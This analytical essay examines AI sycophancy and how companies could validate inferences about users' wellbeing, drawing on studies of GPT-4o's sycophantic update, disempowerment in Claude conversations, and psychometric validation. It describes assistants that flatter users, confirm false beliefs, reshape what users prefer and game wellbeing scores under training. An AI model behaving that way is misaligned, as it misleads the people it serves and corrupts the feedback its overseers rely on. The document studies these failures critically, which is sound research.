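OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 passed a review that included much more than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests. But none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, and some expert testers were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style than about sycophancy.

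OpenAI attributes the training failure to the combined effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the other changes. Together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI still regards the ratings as useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them.

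In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later it promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when trial results look good.

The company wrote this account of its own mistake within days and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. The role described for user feedback is plausible, since training on ratings also made models more sycophantic in the PRISM-X experiment. Long-term satisfaction should be a better target than a thumbs-up, because people have had time to see how the advice turned out. But people can be satisfied for months with something bad for them, so the second promise may matter more than the first.

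### Risky conversations with good ratings

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, looked for disempowerment, a problem related to sycophancy, in everyday use of Claude. In the study's terms, people are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for disempowerment. A doctor, for example, has the potential to disempower a patient but may never harm them.

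They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with nothing relevant in them, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks. These were distorted beliefs (the assistant confirms a delusion), distorted value judgments (the user asks it who is right and accepts the verdict) and distorted actions (the user has it script messages to a partner, word for word).
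3. If a rating was moderate or severe, Opus looked for signs that harm had actually occurred, such as regret or a drastic step taken on a false belief.
4. Software grouped the model's descriptions of the conversations and summarised each group, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe risk. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

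To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three risks, users gave flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This held across subject areas, so a tendency to rate conversations about relationships higher than those about coding, for example, doesn't explain all of the difference.

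Where there were signs of actual harm, ratings differed by the kind of harm. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations better than average, but those who seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own rated theirs much worse. One group had sent messages drafted by Claude to relatives or partners, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

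The researchers recognised harmful actions partly by users' regret, which was one of the main signs they used, so people who never regretted the message, or never came back to mention it, mostly went uncounted. The findings therefore don't show that people generally notice their bad actions. The evidence that people don't notice their false beliefs is more convincing. Most users who had adopted a false belief kept believing it, and they had no reason to rate an assistant poorly when it seemed to have shown them the truth.

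Sharma and colleagues found signs of an adopted false belief in about one conversation in 2,100 and of a harmful action in about one in 5,600. They think the true rates are probably higher, since so much happens after the chat ends. But classifier errors could also make the measured rates too high. With events this rare, one false alarm in every 2,000 harmless conversations would produce as many cases of false belief as they found. Opus came within one severity level of a human rater more than 95% of the time, but a one-level difference between "mild" and "moderate" changes whether a conversation is flagged.

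The researchers list other limits. They studied one company's assistant and looked at each conversation in isolation. People choose whether to give ratings, so those who do may be unusual. Above all, nobody knows how the same person would have rated a less risky answer to the same message. The ratings could also reflect a lasting wish to hand some decisions to someone else, which isn't obviously a mistake.

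Companies often use ratings to train a preference model, which predicts which answers people favour, and then use its scores as the reward when training the final model. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and had one of Anthropic's preference models pick the best. Stronger selection by this model neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering answers by much.

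### Approval and wellbeing over several weeks

Ratings and transcripts can't show whether people ended up better off. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that measured this with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. That is a stronger sign of approval than a thumbs-up, but the advice did not measurably improve their wellbeing.

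In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. Each person got one of five versions of the same model, ranging in manner from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions as more engaging by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the colder versions more engaging. A company choosing a version on first impressions would have overestimated how much people would go on enjoying the friendlier ones.

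People who had talked to the friendlier versions were nevertheless about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. They also felt sadder when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, but mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. The friendlier versions lifted people's mood slightly after each chat, but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health by the end. For emotional health, the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but a tiny benefit over the colder versions.

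This trial shows that liking fades, which isn't quite the same as people disapproving on reflection, because even a rating from the twentieth session is given in the moment. It also shows that people can want more of something while liking it less and gaining no measurable benefit from it.

### Preferences that the assistant changes

The assistant may change what Ruth would approve of later, so her later approval may not be a fixed fact that a company could discover by waiting.

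*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people said whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger. They were then randomly assigned to one or the other for five minutes of text chat. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

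It sounds as though five minutes with an AI won people over, but their initial choices suggest something else:

| Partner in the conversation | Chose AI beforehand | Chose AI for next time | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 |
| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 |

Most of the gap arose because talking to a stranger made people more willing to talk to one again. They had found the stranger much less judgmental than they expected. Those who talked to the AI also came to think better of it, but most of them had already wanted to talk to an AI.

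The evidence of a shift towards AI is clearer over longer use. Shi and colleagues also analysed the 28-day ChatGPT trial in which heavier users ended up lonelier. Over the month, the share of participants who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (they could choose both). The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 points among people assigned personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those assigned impersonal ones. These are stated preferences, and nobody tracked whom the participants actually turned to.

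An assistant can also change how people see the alternatives to it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 592 people discuss a personal dilemma with either a sycophantic or a neutral version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic group expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand would take more effort than the neutral group did. The effect was small, at 0.18 standard deviations, which means that a random person from the sycophantic group would expect more effort than a random person from the neutral group about 55% of the time. Participants only predicted how much effort the conversation would take, without having it.

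A three-week study by the same team supports the same conclusion. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 among those who talked to the neutral version, although they spent no less time with others. The researchers chose topics on which the user was considering something unwise, so the difference may be smaller in ordinary use.

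Switching off an assistant's memory probably wouldn't prevent such changes. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. How competent, useful and close the AI seemed to them depended more on repeated use than on whether it had any information about them.

### Should the earlier or the later preference count?

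Suppose that in September Ruth would rather call her sister after a bad day, but by March she would rather talk to her AI assistant. A company that wants to respect her preferences has to decide which of these two to follow.

The case for her September preference is that it didn't depend on the product being evaluated. If only the March preference counts, an assistant can earn approval by changing what she wants, and the better it is at this, the higher it will score. Even a company with good intentions could end up training its assistant to make users easy to please.

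The argument for going by Ruth's March preference is that she now knows what she is choosing between. In September she was guessing, and people guess badly. Participants in the five-minute experiments underrated both the AI's support and the stranger's tolerance. Ruth also has to live with the arrangement as she is now, not as she was in September. Holding her to her old preference would treat every change of mind as damage, even those that come from learning something.

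A third answer depends on whether Ruth would accept the change if she knew what had caused it, regardless of the dates. She might now prefer the assistant because it is available at eleven at night, when her sister is asleep, and knowing that might not bother her. But if months of easy agreement from the assistant have made her sister's honest objections feel tiring, she might mind a great deal.

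The third answer seems best because it keeps what is right in the other two. It lets experience change Ruth's mind but gives the assistant no credit for wearing her down. In practice, both may have changed her mind, and she can't easily tell how much each contributed. She would also be judging this in March, by standards the assistant may have shifted too. Someone who has grown used to constant agreement may see nothing wrong with it. When her earlier and later preferences conflict, evidence of benefit can help, such as whether she has become lonelier. But it can't settle the matter alone, because people are free to choose things that don't make them happier.

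### Is it paternalistic to discount a thumbs-up?

An obvious objection is that Ruth is an adult who said she liked the answer, and a company that discounts her rating is claiming to know her mind better than she does. People are entitled to enjoy flattery and to take bad advice. Staff at an AI company who try to imagine what she would want "on reflection" may also substitute their own preferences for hers.

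The disempowerment study lends this some support. Sharma and colleagues hold that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, and that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own risks disempowering that user, however good its intentions. An assistant would make this mistake if it refused to encourage Ruth before a job interview because encouragement might be sycophantic, even though she knows what she is asking for.

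But the objection is much weaker against a company that merely stops using thumbs-up as a training reward. Ruth still gets her answer, and a thumbs-up is not a request to change the assistant for everyone else. The company has to choose a default manner for its model anyway, and if it bases that manner on instant ratings, it is also deciding for other people.

Letting users pick a style, as OpenAI proposed after the GPT-4o episode, respects their choice more directly but may not reduce sycophancy. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. If informed choice is all that matters, this is a good outcome provided that participants knew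 what they were choosing, but they had exchanged three messages with each AI and didn't know about any effects on their social lives.

The best reply to the charge of paternalism is that a company can ask people later instead of deciding for them. A week after the lesson, the assistant could ask Ruth whether the plan worked and whether she would want that kind of help again. If she changes her mind, she has overruled her earlier rating herself. Researchers at Anthropic similarly suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time.

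Asking users later whether they approve works well for a lesson plan, because the teacher will have seen how the lesson went. It works badly when an assistant has helped convince someone that their neighbours are spying on them, because that person will still sincerely approve a week later. Their approval isn't informed, and somebody has to be willing to say so. Some situations also can't wait for a follow-up. Sharma and colleagues accept that when a user is in acute crisis, immediate safety should come before concerns about empowerment.

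Ruth could also decide in advance. On a calm Sunday, she might tell the assistant to criticise her lesson plans frankly, even if she grumbles about it. If she then gives a blunt comment a thumbs-down on Thursday night, the assistant follows her instruction by staying blunt. She has to be able to cancel that instruction, but if she tries during an argument about fractions, the assistant might reasonably ask once whether she means it for good or just for tonight.

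## How to validate an inference about a user

An assistant can check its guess about Ruth immediately by asking her what she means, but a company that relies on thousands of such guesses has to check them systematically. How strict the check should be depends on how the company will use the guesses.

### Start with the use

| Use of the estimate | What a mistake does | Evidence it needs most |
|---|---|---|
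| Adjusting the tone of one reply | Ruth gets an awkward answer | Accuracy for one person at one moment |
| Offering crisis help | Someone in danger gets nothing, or users stop confiding | The share of cases missed, including among severely ill people |
| Tracking average wellbeing | The company misjudges whether its product helps | Unbiased averages across groups and over time, counting people who leave |
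| Training a model | The assistant changes for everyone | Proof that raising the score makes people better off |

Repeatability is the easiest property to test, because it requires nothing from users. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska ran segments of call-centre recordings through three models four times each. The models scored the callers on 213 measures, such as mood, engagement and intention, and only 31 met the study's criteria.

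With Gemini 2.0 Flash, measures of how efficiently a conversation was going had an average reliability of 0.51 for a single run and 0.80 for the average of four runs, almost exactly what the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. An analyst studying last month's calls can average four runs, but an assistant replying to a user usually has only one. A measure can therefore be reliable enough for research but too erratic to use for adjusting a reply.

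Repeatability is only a minimum requirement. A model that took every sarcastic remark for joy would pass the test perfectly.

Averaging across users doesn't remove every error. Estimates made from weak evidence, like those of the Ash chatbot's depression model, cluster around the overall mean, which makes changes look smaller. With a correlation of 0.67, if the model responds to changes as it does to differences between people, a real improvement of 2 points in users' average PHQ-9 score would show up as about 0.9 points, even with a million users.

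### Criteria with different errors

The company next has to name the construct, since feelings, life satisfaction and symptoms each need their own criterion. No criterion is free of error, so the aim is to find one whose errors have little to do with those of the estimate:

- Repeated momentary reports, collected by experience sampling, depend little on memory. They are still self-reports, so someone who plays down their feelings will do it there too.
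- Clinical interviews let a trained person ask what an answer means. They are expensive, and patients can conceal things from clinicians.
- People who know the user can see irritability or withdrawal that the user hasn't noticed. They can't see what the user hides from them.
- Later outcomes, such as sick leave or medical costs, don't depend on how someone uses a rating scale. They do depend on money, employers and access to care.

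Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models*, show how much it matters what an inference is checked against. At a psychological centre in Zhengzhou, China, 115 people answered questions about depression from a version of ChatGPT, which scored their free-text answers on a seven-item scale. They also filled in the PHQ-9, a self-report depression questionnaire. Psychiatrists had already diagnosed 28 of them with depression.

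The chatbot agreed only moderately with the PHQ-9 (kappa 0.43), but it agreed well with the psychiatrists (kappa 0.72), and better than the PHQ-9 did (kappa 0.55). The people with depression had a median PHQ-9 score of only 6, far below the usual cut-off of 10, so the questionnaire was a poor standard in this group.

The chatbot's lead over the PHQ-9 is smaller than the paper suggests. The paper reports the PHQ-9's agreement with the psychiatrists as 71.4%, but that figure is its sensitivity. The published figures imply that the PHQ-9 agreed with the psychiatrists on 95 of the 115 people and the chatbot on 102. The researchers also chose the best cut-off for each measure using these same people, which makes both measures look more accurate than they are. For safety, they didn't invite 12 people with severe depression, so the result is weak evidence about using such a chatbot in a crisis.

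### The multitrait–multimethod matrix

A single correlation can't show whether an estimate measures the intended construct or something broader. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and looking at all the correlations together. Here is an invented example, with reliabilities in brackets:

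| | Depression, AI | Anxiety, AI | Depression, questionnaire | Anxiety, questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, AI | (0.90) | | | |
| Anxiety, AI | 0.85 | (0.90) | | |
| Depression, questionnaire | 0.55 | 0.50 | (0.88) | |
| Anxiety, questionnaire | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | (0.88) |

The AI's estimates of depression and anxiety correlate with each other at 0.85, but each correlates with its own questionnaire at only 0.55. The depression estimate also predicts the anxiety questionnaire nearly as well as the depression one (0.50 against 0.55). Both estimates are probably measuring general distress, or how much people talk about their troubles. Readers would miss this if a company reported only the two figures of 0.55 and said that its AI agrees with established measures of both traits. The estimates might be good enough for deciding whether to ask Ruth how she is, but not for telling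 her that she seems depressed when she is worried about her mother.

A model's estimates can agree well with questionnaires and still barely distinguish depression from anxiety. In *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* (Gu, Kjell and colleagues, 2025), 963 people described their depression and their worry by choosing words from a list or by writing words, phrases or full texts. Estimates from models trained on all of these answers at once had an average correlation of 0.78 with the questionnaire scores. But the models' estimates for the PHQ-9 and for an anxiety questionnaire correlated with each other at 0.93. That correlation fell to 0.56 when the estimates came from separate texts, one about depression and one about worry. An ordinary chat doesn't separate the two topics, so an assistant is closer to the 0.93 case.

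The answers contained information that distinguishes depression from anxiety. Models trained directly on the difference between a person's depression and anxiety scores predicted that difference at 0.38 from all the answers, better than from any single answer. Training on each total score separately seems to have rewarded models for picking up what the two totals share.

Validation also fails when two methods' scores for the same trait barely correlate. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two automatic ways of profiling people from text, and their scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average. The two methods disagree about who is high and who is low. The paper attributes the low correlation to the methods "producing different absolute values", but adding ten points to everybody's score would leave the correlation unchanged. Low correlations between different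 traits aren't evidence of validity in this case, because two sets of random numbers would have them too.

Another check, which takes almost no work, is to pair each person's inferred scores with someone else's questionnaire answers and recalculate how well they agree. Only a measure that falls sharply after this shuffle can be evidence that a system is tracking an individual user. Lin (2026) did this in *COMPASS 2.0*, after scoring interviews with 275 people on 25 symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress. The correlation between individual people's estimated and reported depression scores fell from 0.54 to around zero. A measure of how well the overall pattern of symptoms in speech matched the pattern in the questionnaires stayed at exactly 0.33, because it compares correlations between symptoms across the whole group and doesn't depend on which answers belong to whom.

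Lin also found that the better-matched scores mainly reflected how distressed people were overall. Estimates for a symptom correlated only 0.005 to 0.073 more with that symptom in the questionnaire than with other symptoms. Some of the apparent structure came from the wording of the questions. Both questionnaires ask about sleep in nearly the same words, so mentioning sleep raises both scores, whatever the person says about it. One of the scoring methods barely distinguished a statement from its opposite.

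### Does the estimate add anything to asking?

An estimate can be accurate and still be useless if a question would have done the job. Incremental validity is the improvement in predicting the criterion when the estimate is added to what the company already has, such as Ruth's Friday answer. One measure of it is the partial correlation, which is the correlation between the estimate and the criterion that remains after removing what the answer explains:

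partial correlation = (e − q × s) / √((1 − q²)(1 − s²))

Here *e* is the estimate's correlation with the criterion, *q* is the answer's correlation with the criterion, and *s* is the correlation between the estimate and the answer. If *e* = 0.5, *q* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.14, and using both measures explains 50% of the variance in the criterion instead of the 49% explained by the answer alone. A company could therefore truthfully advertise the 0.5 correlation even though the estimate adds almost nothing to the answer.

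The most thorough recent test is *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), which used recorded interviews with 1,437 people who had responded to the attack on the World Trade Center, a questionnaire on post-traumatic stress, medical records and a follow-up about a year later. GPT-5's estimates correlated at 0.52 with the questionnaire in one configuration and at almost exactly zero with a measure of problem drinking. They also identified people with recorded diagnoses of post-traumatic stress (AUC 0.75) better than people with depression (0.69) or anxiety (0.64). These results are some evidence that the estimates were specific to post-traumatic stress, though the difference from depression was small.

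After accounting for the questionnaire, the estimates had a partial correlation of 0.28 with current spending on mental healthcare, 0.13 with symptoms at the follow-up and 0.09 with spending at the follow-up. Squaring these gives about 8%, 2% and 1% of the variance that the questionnaire left unexplained. The correlation with current spending may partly reflect people mentioning in the interview that they were in treatment, which would reveal a current cost but nothing new about their symptoms.

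We should also expect any second measure to improve accuracy somewhat, because the questionnaire contains random error. A fairer test would compare the estimate's improvement with that from a second questionnaire or one more question. The PHQ-9 took people a median of 47 seconds in the larger of Gu and colleagues' two samples, so an estimate that is only as accurate as the PHQ-9 saves Ruth less than a minute.

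Even when an estimate adds nothing to a user's own answer, a company can justify using it for convenience, because many users never answer. The company then has to validate the estimate among those users, who were absent from the Ash test.

### Calibration, and when to ask instead

An estimate used for decisions should come with a calibrated probability. If a system assigns each of 100 users a 30% chance of being distressed, about 30 of them should turn out to be distressed.

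Jin and colleagues' data show why a bare yes or no isn't enough. They treated a chatbot score of 3 or more as positive. Their published figures imply that 11 people scored exactly 3, of whom three had depression. Of the six who scored 4, four did, and so did all 18 who scored higher. A person who just reached the cut-off was therefore more likely not to be depressed, yet got the same label as someone far above it. (The paper also reports a calibration slope and intercept, but these are the coefficients of an equation fitted to the same people's raw scores, so they don't test calibration. That would take new people.)

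A system can also abstain, or decline to give an estimate, when the evidence is too weak. Li and colleagues did something similar when they compared life-history and diagnostic interviews. They had the models rate how strongly the transcript supported each symptom, then changed every weakly supported "yes" to "no". For GPT-4 Turbo, this raised the correlation between life-history estimates and interviewers' symptom counts from 0.57 to 0.64, because the models had marked too many symptoms as present. But if an assistant has hardly any evidence about whether Ruth is depressed, it should store "unknown", because "no sign of depression" would be falsely reassuring.

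In conversation, an assistant that isn't sure can ask. Suppose Ruth writes, "I can't keep doing this, just give me the answers to question 6." She may be fed up with marking or close to breaking down, and the assistant puts the chance of real distress at 30%. Count an unnecessary sympathetic speech as a cost of 1, ignoring real distress as 4, and interrupting her with a question as 0.2. Suppose, too, that a distressed user admits it four times in five when asked. The expected costs are:

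- Assume that she is distressed: 0.7 × 1 = 0.70
- Ignore the remark: 0.3 × 4 = 1.20
- Ask: 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.44

The assistant should give her the answers and ask one question that doesn't invite a quick yes, such as "Is it the marking, or is it more than that tonight?" Given the values assigned to each outcome, asking is best when the chance of distress is between about 6% and 44%. If the assistant estimates 30% when the true figure is 3%, it will pester people who are fine.

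The weights given to each kind of error are invented, and they would be very different for suicidal thoughts. Missing someone in danger is much worse than asking an unneeded question, so the assistant should ask even when suicidal thoughts are much less likely, and offer a crisis line without waiting for the reply. It shouldn't withdraw that offer if the person denies having such thoughts, since a denial is weak evidence of safety.

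### A call for later follow-ups

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one assistant mode built for long-term wellbeing that users could choose to turn on. To evaluate it, they propose opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, using established questionnaires and outcomes specific to the person's decision, such as whether they regret it. They want companies to compare results across groups, especially whom the assistant agrees with, disagrees with or refuses, and to repeat the tests after major updates.

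These proposals are sensible, but an opt-in follow-up has the same weakness as the Friday check-in: the people who reply weeks later may be the ones for whom things went well. The position paper also leaves open how a company would establish that its measures work. Kaliosis and colleagues come closest to establishing this, using several criteria and a later outcome. But each person gave only one interview, so the study can't show whether the estimates track changes in a person over time, and it didn't include everyday chats with an assistant.

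### A design for 1,000 users

Suppose 1,000 users of Ruth's assistant agree to join a study of about five months. Each Friday they rate their week from 1 to 5, and software uses that rating and their chats to estimate how pleasant the week felt. The company wants to use the estimates to report average wellbeing and to decide when the assistant should ask a follow-up question. For the first 13 weeks, the assistant doesn't act on the estimates, so that its reactions can't influence what people write.

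**Thresholds.** Before collecting data, the company publishes its criteria for success. The estimate must correlate above 0.5 with momentary reports and explain at least five percentage points more variance than the Friday answer alone. When it gives a 20% chance of a bad week, bad weeks must occur about 10% to 30% of the time. The company also states what it will do if the estimate meets only some of these criteria, such as reporting averages without changing individual replies.

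Gu and colleagues fixed their models and a minimum correlation of 0.50, then tested 145 new people more than three years after the first group. The correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.79, so every model passed. But with 145 people, an observed 0.60 is compatible with a true value as low as 0.48. A stricter rule would require the whole margin of error to lie above the threshold. A second sample also matters because results can differ between groups. In Lin's study, one method showed a small ability to tell symptoms apart in the first group of interviews and almost none in the second, while two other methods did the reverse.

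**People who don't answer.** Suppose that on a given Friday 600 of 1,000 users answer in the app, with an average of 3.6 on a scale of 1 to 5. The company telephones a random 100 of the 400 who didn't answer, and 70 reply, with an average of 3.0. If those 70 are representative of all 400, the average for all 1,000 users is 3.36. The 30 who still don't reply stand for 120 users. If all 120 would have answered 1, the average would be 3.12, and if all would have answered 5, it would be 3.60, leaving aside sampling error. Without the calls, the average could have been anywhere from 2.56 to 4.16. The company should also telephone 50 people who answered in the app, since people may answer differently on the phone.

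The company asks a random 150 users, including some who skip Fridays, for momentary reports five times a day, for one week near the start and another near the end. If 120 of them complete both weeks, the observed correlation has to reach about 0.62 before the company can claim that the true one exceeds 0.5. The company needs the second week to test changes within a person. Each prompt covers both low mood and worry because the multitrait–multimethod matrix requires a second trait.

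Having users re-rate an old week can help show whether their standards have changed. In week 13, 200 users rate week 2 again and another 200 rate week 11 again. Both groups rely on memory, but standards have had little time to change since week 11. If the first group rates week 2 0.4 points lower than it did at the time, and the second group rates week 11 0.1 points lower, about 0.3 points may come from a changed standard. Longer forgetting could also explain the difference, so everyone also rates the same description of a fictional teacher's week at the start and end of the study, which doesn't require them to remember a week of their own.

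Comparing accuracy between two groups of 60 in the momentary sample would be nearly useless, because a study this small would usually miss even a gap as large as the one Rai and colleagues found between White and Black Facebook users. Detecting a gap that size four times in five takes about 200 people in each group, which many companies will find the hardest part to pay for. A report of "no significant differences" between small groups is very weak evidence that the inference is equally accurate for both.

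A delayed follow-up tests whether acting on the estimates helps users, which accuracy alone doesn't show. From week 14, the assistant acts on its estimates for a random half of the users for four weeks. A month later, all users get a short life satisfaction questionnaire and are asked whether they would want the same kind of help again. If 750 reply, the company has a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two groups.

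Each blind spot has a step that can expose at least part of it:

| Blind spot | Step that would expose it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Careless answers | One reversed question, and the time taken to answer | A few seconds per user |
| Missing answers | Telephoning a random sample of silent users | About 150 calls |
| Faulty memory | Momentary reports | 70 interruptions each for 150 people |
| Changed standards | Re-rating an old week, and a fictional week rated twice | Two or three extra questions |
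| Groups using the scale differently | Comparing their ratings of the fictional week | Asking people which group they belong to |
| Unequal accuracy between groups | 200 people per group giving momentary reports | Nearly three times as many prompts |
| One method measuring general distress | Two traits in the momentary reports | One more item per prompt |
| An estimate that adds nothing | Comparison with the Friday answer alone | No new data |
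| An unstable model | Running the same chats four times | Four times the computing for a sample |
| A general wish that fits only some tasks | Short and long answers to the same request, side by side | An interrupted task |
| Approval without benefit | Random assignment and the delayed follow-up | Half the users wait for a feature that may help |
| Concealment | Partly, a confidential interview by someone outside the company | About an hour per person |

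Concealment is the problem these checks are most likely to miss, because someone who hides their distress from the app, the caller and the interviewer will look well in every comparison.

A company on a small budget should keep the calls to silent users and the momentary reports, since no analysis of existing data can replace them. If it also wants to claim that it detects depression, it needs clinical interviews. If 10% of users are depressed, 100 random interviews would find only about 10 cases. The company would have to interview a larger share of the people with high estimates, still interview enough people with low estimates to find out whom it misses, and then weight the results to represent the full group.

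### Burden, privacy and consent to a health inference

An obvious objection to this design is that it asks participants many questions to test a method meant to avoid asking users questions. At 20 seconds each, 70 prompts take about 23 minutes over the two weeks, but they interrupt lessons, meals and sleep. The burden is easier to defend because it falls on a paid sample of 150 rather than on all users indefinitely. It also gives a company a reason to consider the cheaper alternative of asking users a good question and not analyzing their chats.

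Testing an estimate creates a privacy risk because researchers have to link a person's conversations with a diagnosis, a questionnaire or medical costs, and the linked file is more sensitive than either part. Anderson and colleagues consider the objection that long-term measurement could encourage surveillance. They reply that outcome data should be opt-in and minimal, and that companies already optimise for engagement without checking how this affects people. This is a fair criticism of current practice, but it doesn't show that collecting more data is the remedy, since a company could instead stop optimising for engagement.

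Ruth can agree to a Friday check-in without agreeing to an estimate of depression. The company may learn something from the estimate that she hasn't told anyone or doesn't know herself. It should therefore get separate consent to estimate her mood, to link the estimate to other records and to train on the result. She should be able to see the estimate, correct it, and refuse it without losing access to the assistant. PRISM-X participants found inferences about their psychology much less acceptable than methods based on what they had deliberately told a system.

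Research rules don't always require researchers to ask each person for consent. An ethics board classed the Ash study as exempt under a US category that doesn't require consent for research on existing records in which people can't readily be identified. That may be reasonable for a one-off analysis, but it is a poor basis for a feature that then estimates the health of named users.

Asking for consent also makes the validation less representative. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, and Krzemińska and colleagues cite research in which users changed how they communicated once they expected a system to analyse it. Testing people secretly would avoid this, but many would object to being treated that way. It is better to accept the limitation and restrict the feature to people who have also agreed to it.

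Researchers who look for distress will find some, so they need a plan for responding to it. Jin and colleagues had a psychiatrist on duty in case anyone's answers suggested danger. An online study of 1,000 people needs an equivalent, and participants should know beforehand under what circumstances someone might contact them.

### When the measure becomes a target

If a company starts training its assistant to raise a wellbeing estimate that passed every test, the validation may no longer apply. The tests showed that the estimate tracked wellbeing while nobody was trying to raise the estimate.

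An assistant could raise Ruth's score by helping her sleep. It could also raise it by steering the conversation away from her mother's illness, ending each chat on a joke, or asking the check-in question right after a compliment. Training on the score doesn't favor helping her sleep, and the other methods are easier. Anderson and colleagues point out that real benefits arrive late and are hard to observe, so training relies on whatever signal is frequent and easy to collect.

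Even a good measure of wellbeing can mislead a company that selects for it. If a score is the sum of real benefit and cheerful talk, and the two vary equally and independently between possible versions of the assistant, the score correlates with benefit at 0.71, which is higher than for most estimates of wellbeing. But if the company tries many versions and keeps the one with the highest score, on average half of the apparent gain will be cheerful talk. More intense training could increase that share, because a chatbot can keep making the transcript more cheerful after it has reached the limit of how much it can improve someone's week.

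Anderson and colleagues describe several possible training signals. The easiest to collect are features of a single reply, such as whether it offers support without endorsing a doubtful belief. Another is a model's prediction, from part of a conversation, of how things will turn out. The hardest to collect is a direct comparison of conversations by their later results, such as how much people regretted what they did. The first two only predict benefit, so an assistant trained on them can learn to exploit their errors. Later results are harder to fake, but if they are self-reports, an assistant could still learn to change people's standards or persuade them that they have nothing to regret.

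The practical safeguard is to keep a measure that the company never trains on. After each update, the company could collect momentary reports from a fresh random sample and compare them with the trained score. If the score has risen by half a point and the reports haven't changed, the score has stopped working as a measure of wellbeing. Even if the company didn't train on the score, it would need to retest, because a new model can behave differently. In the call-centre study, measures related to personalisation had an average single-run reliability of 0.98 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.85 with its successor.

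The untouched measure will also become less reliable if the company uses it to choose between versions, since repeatedly choosing the version that scores best is a slow form of training. Giving the data to an outside group that reports only whether an update passed would slow this down. The people building the assistant then couldn't see exactly what they had to do to pass, which they will find frustrating when an update fails.
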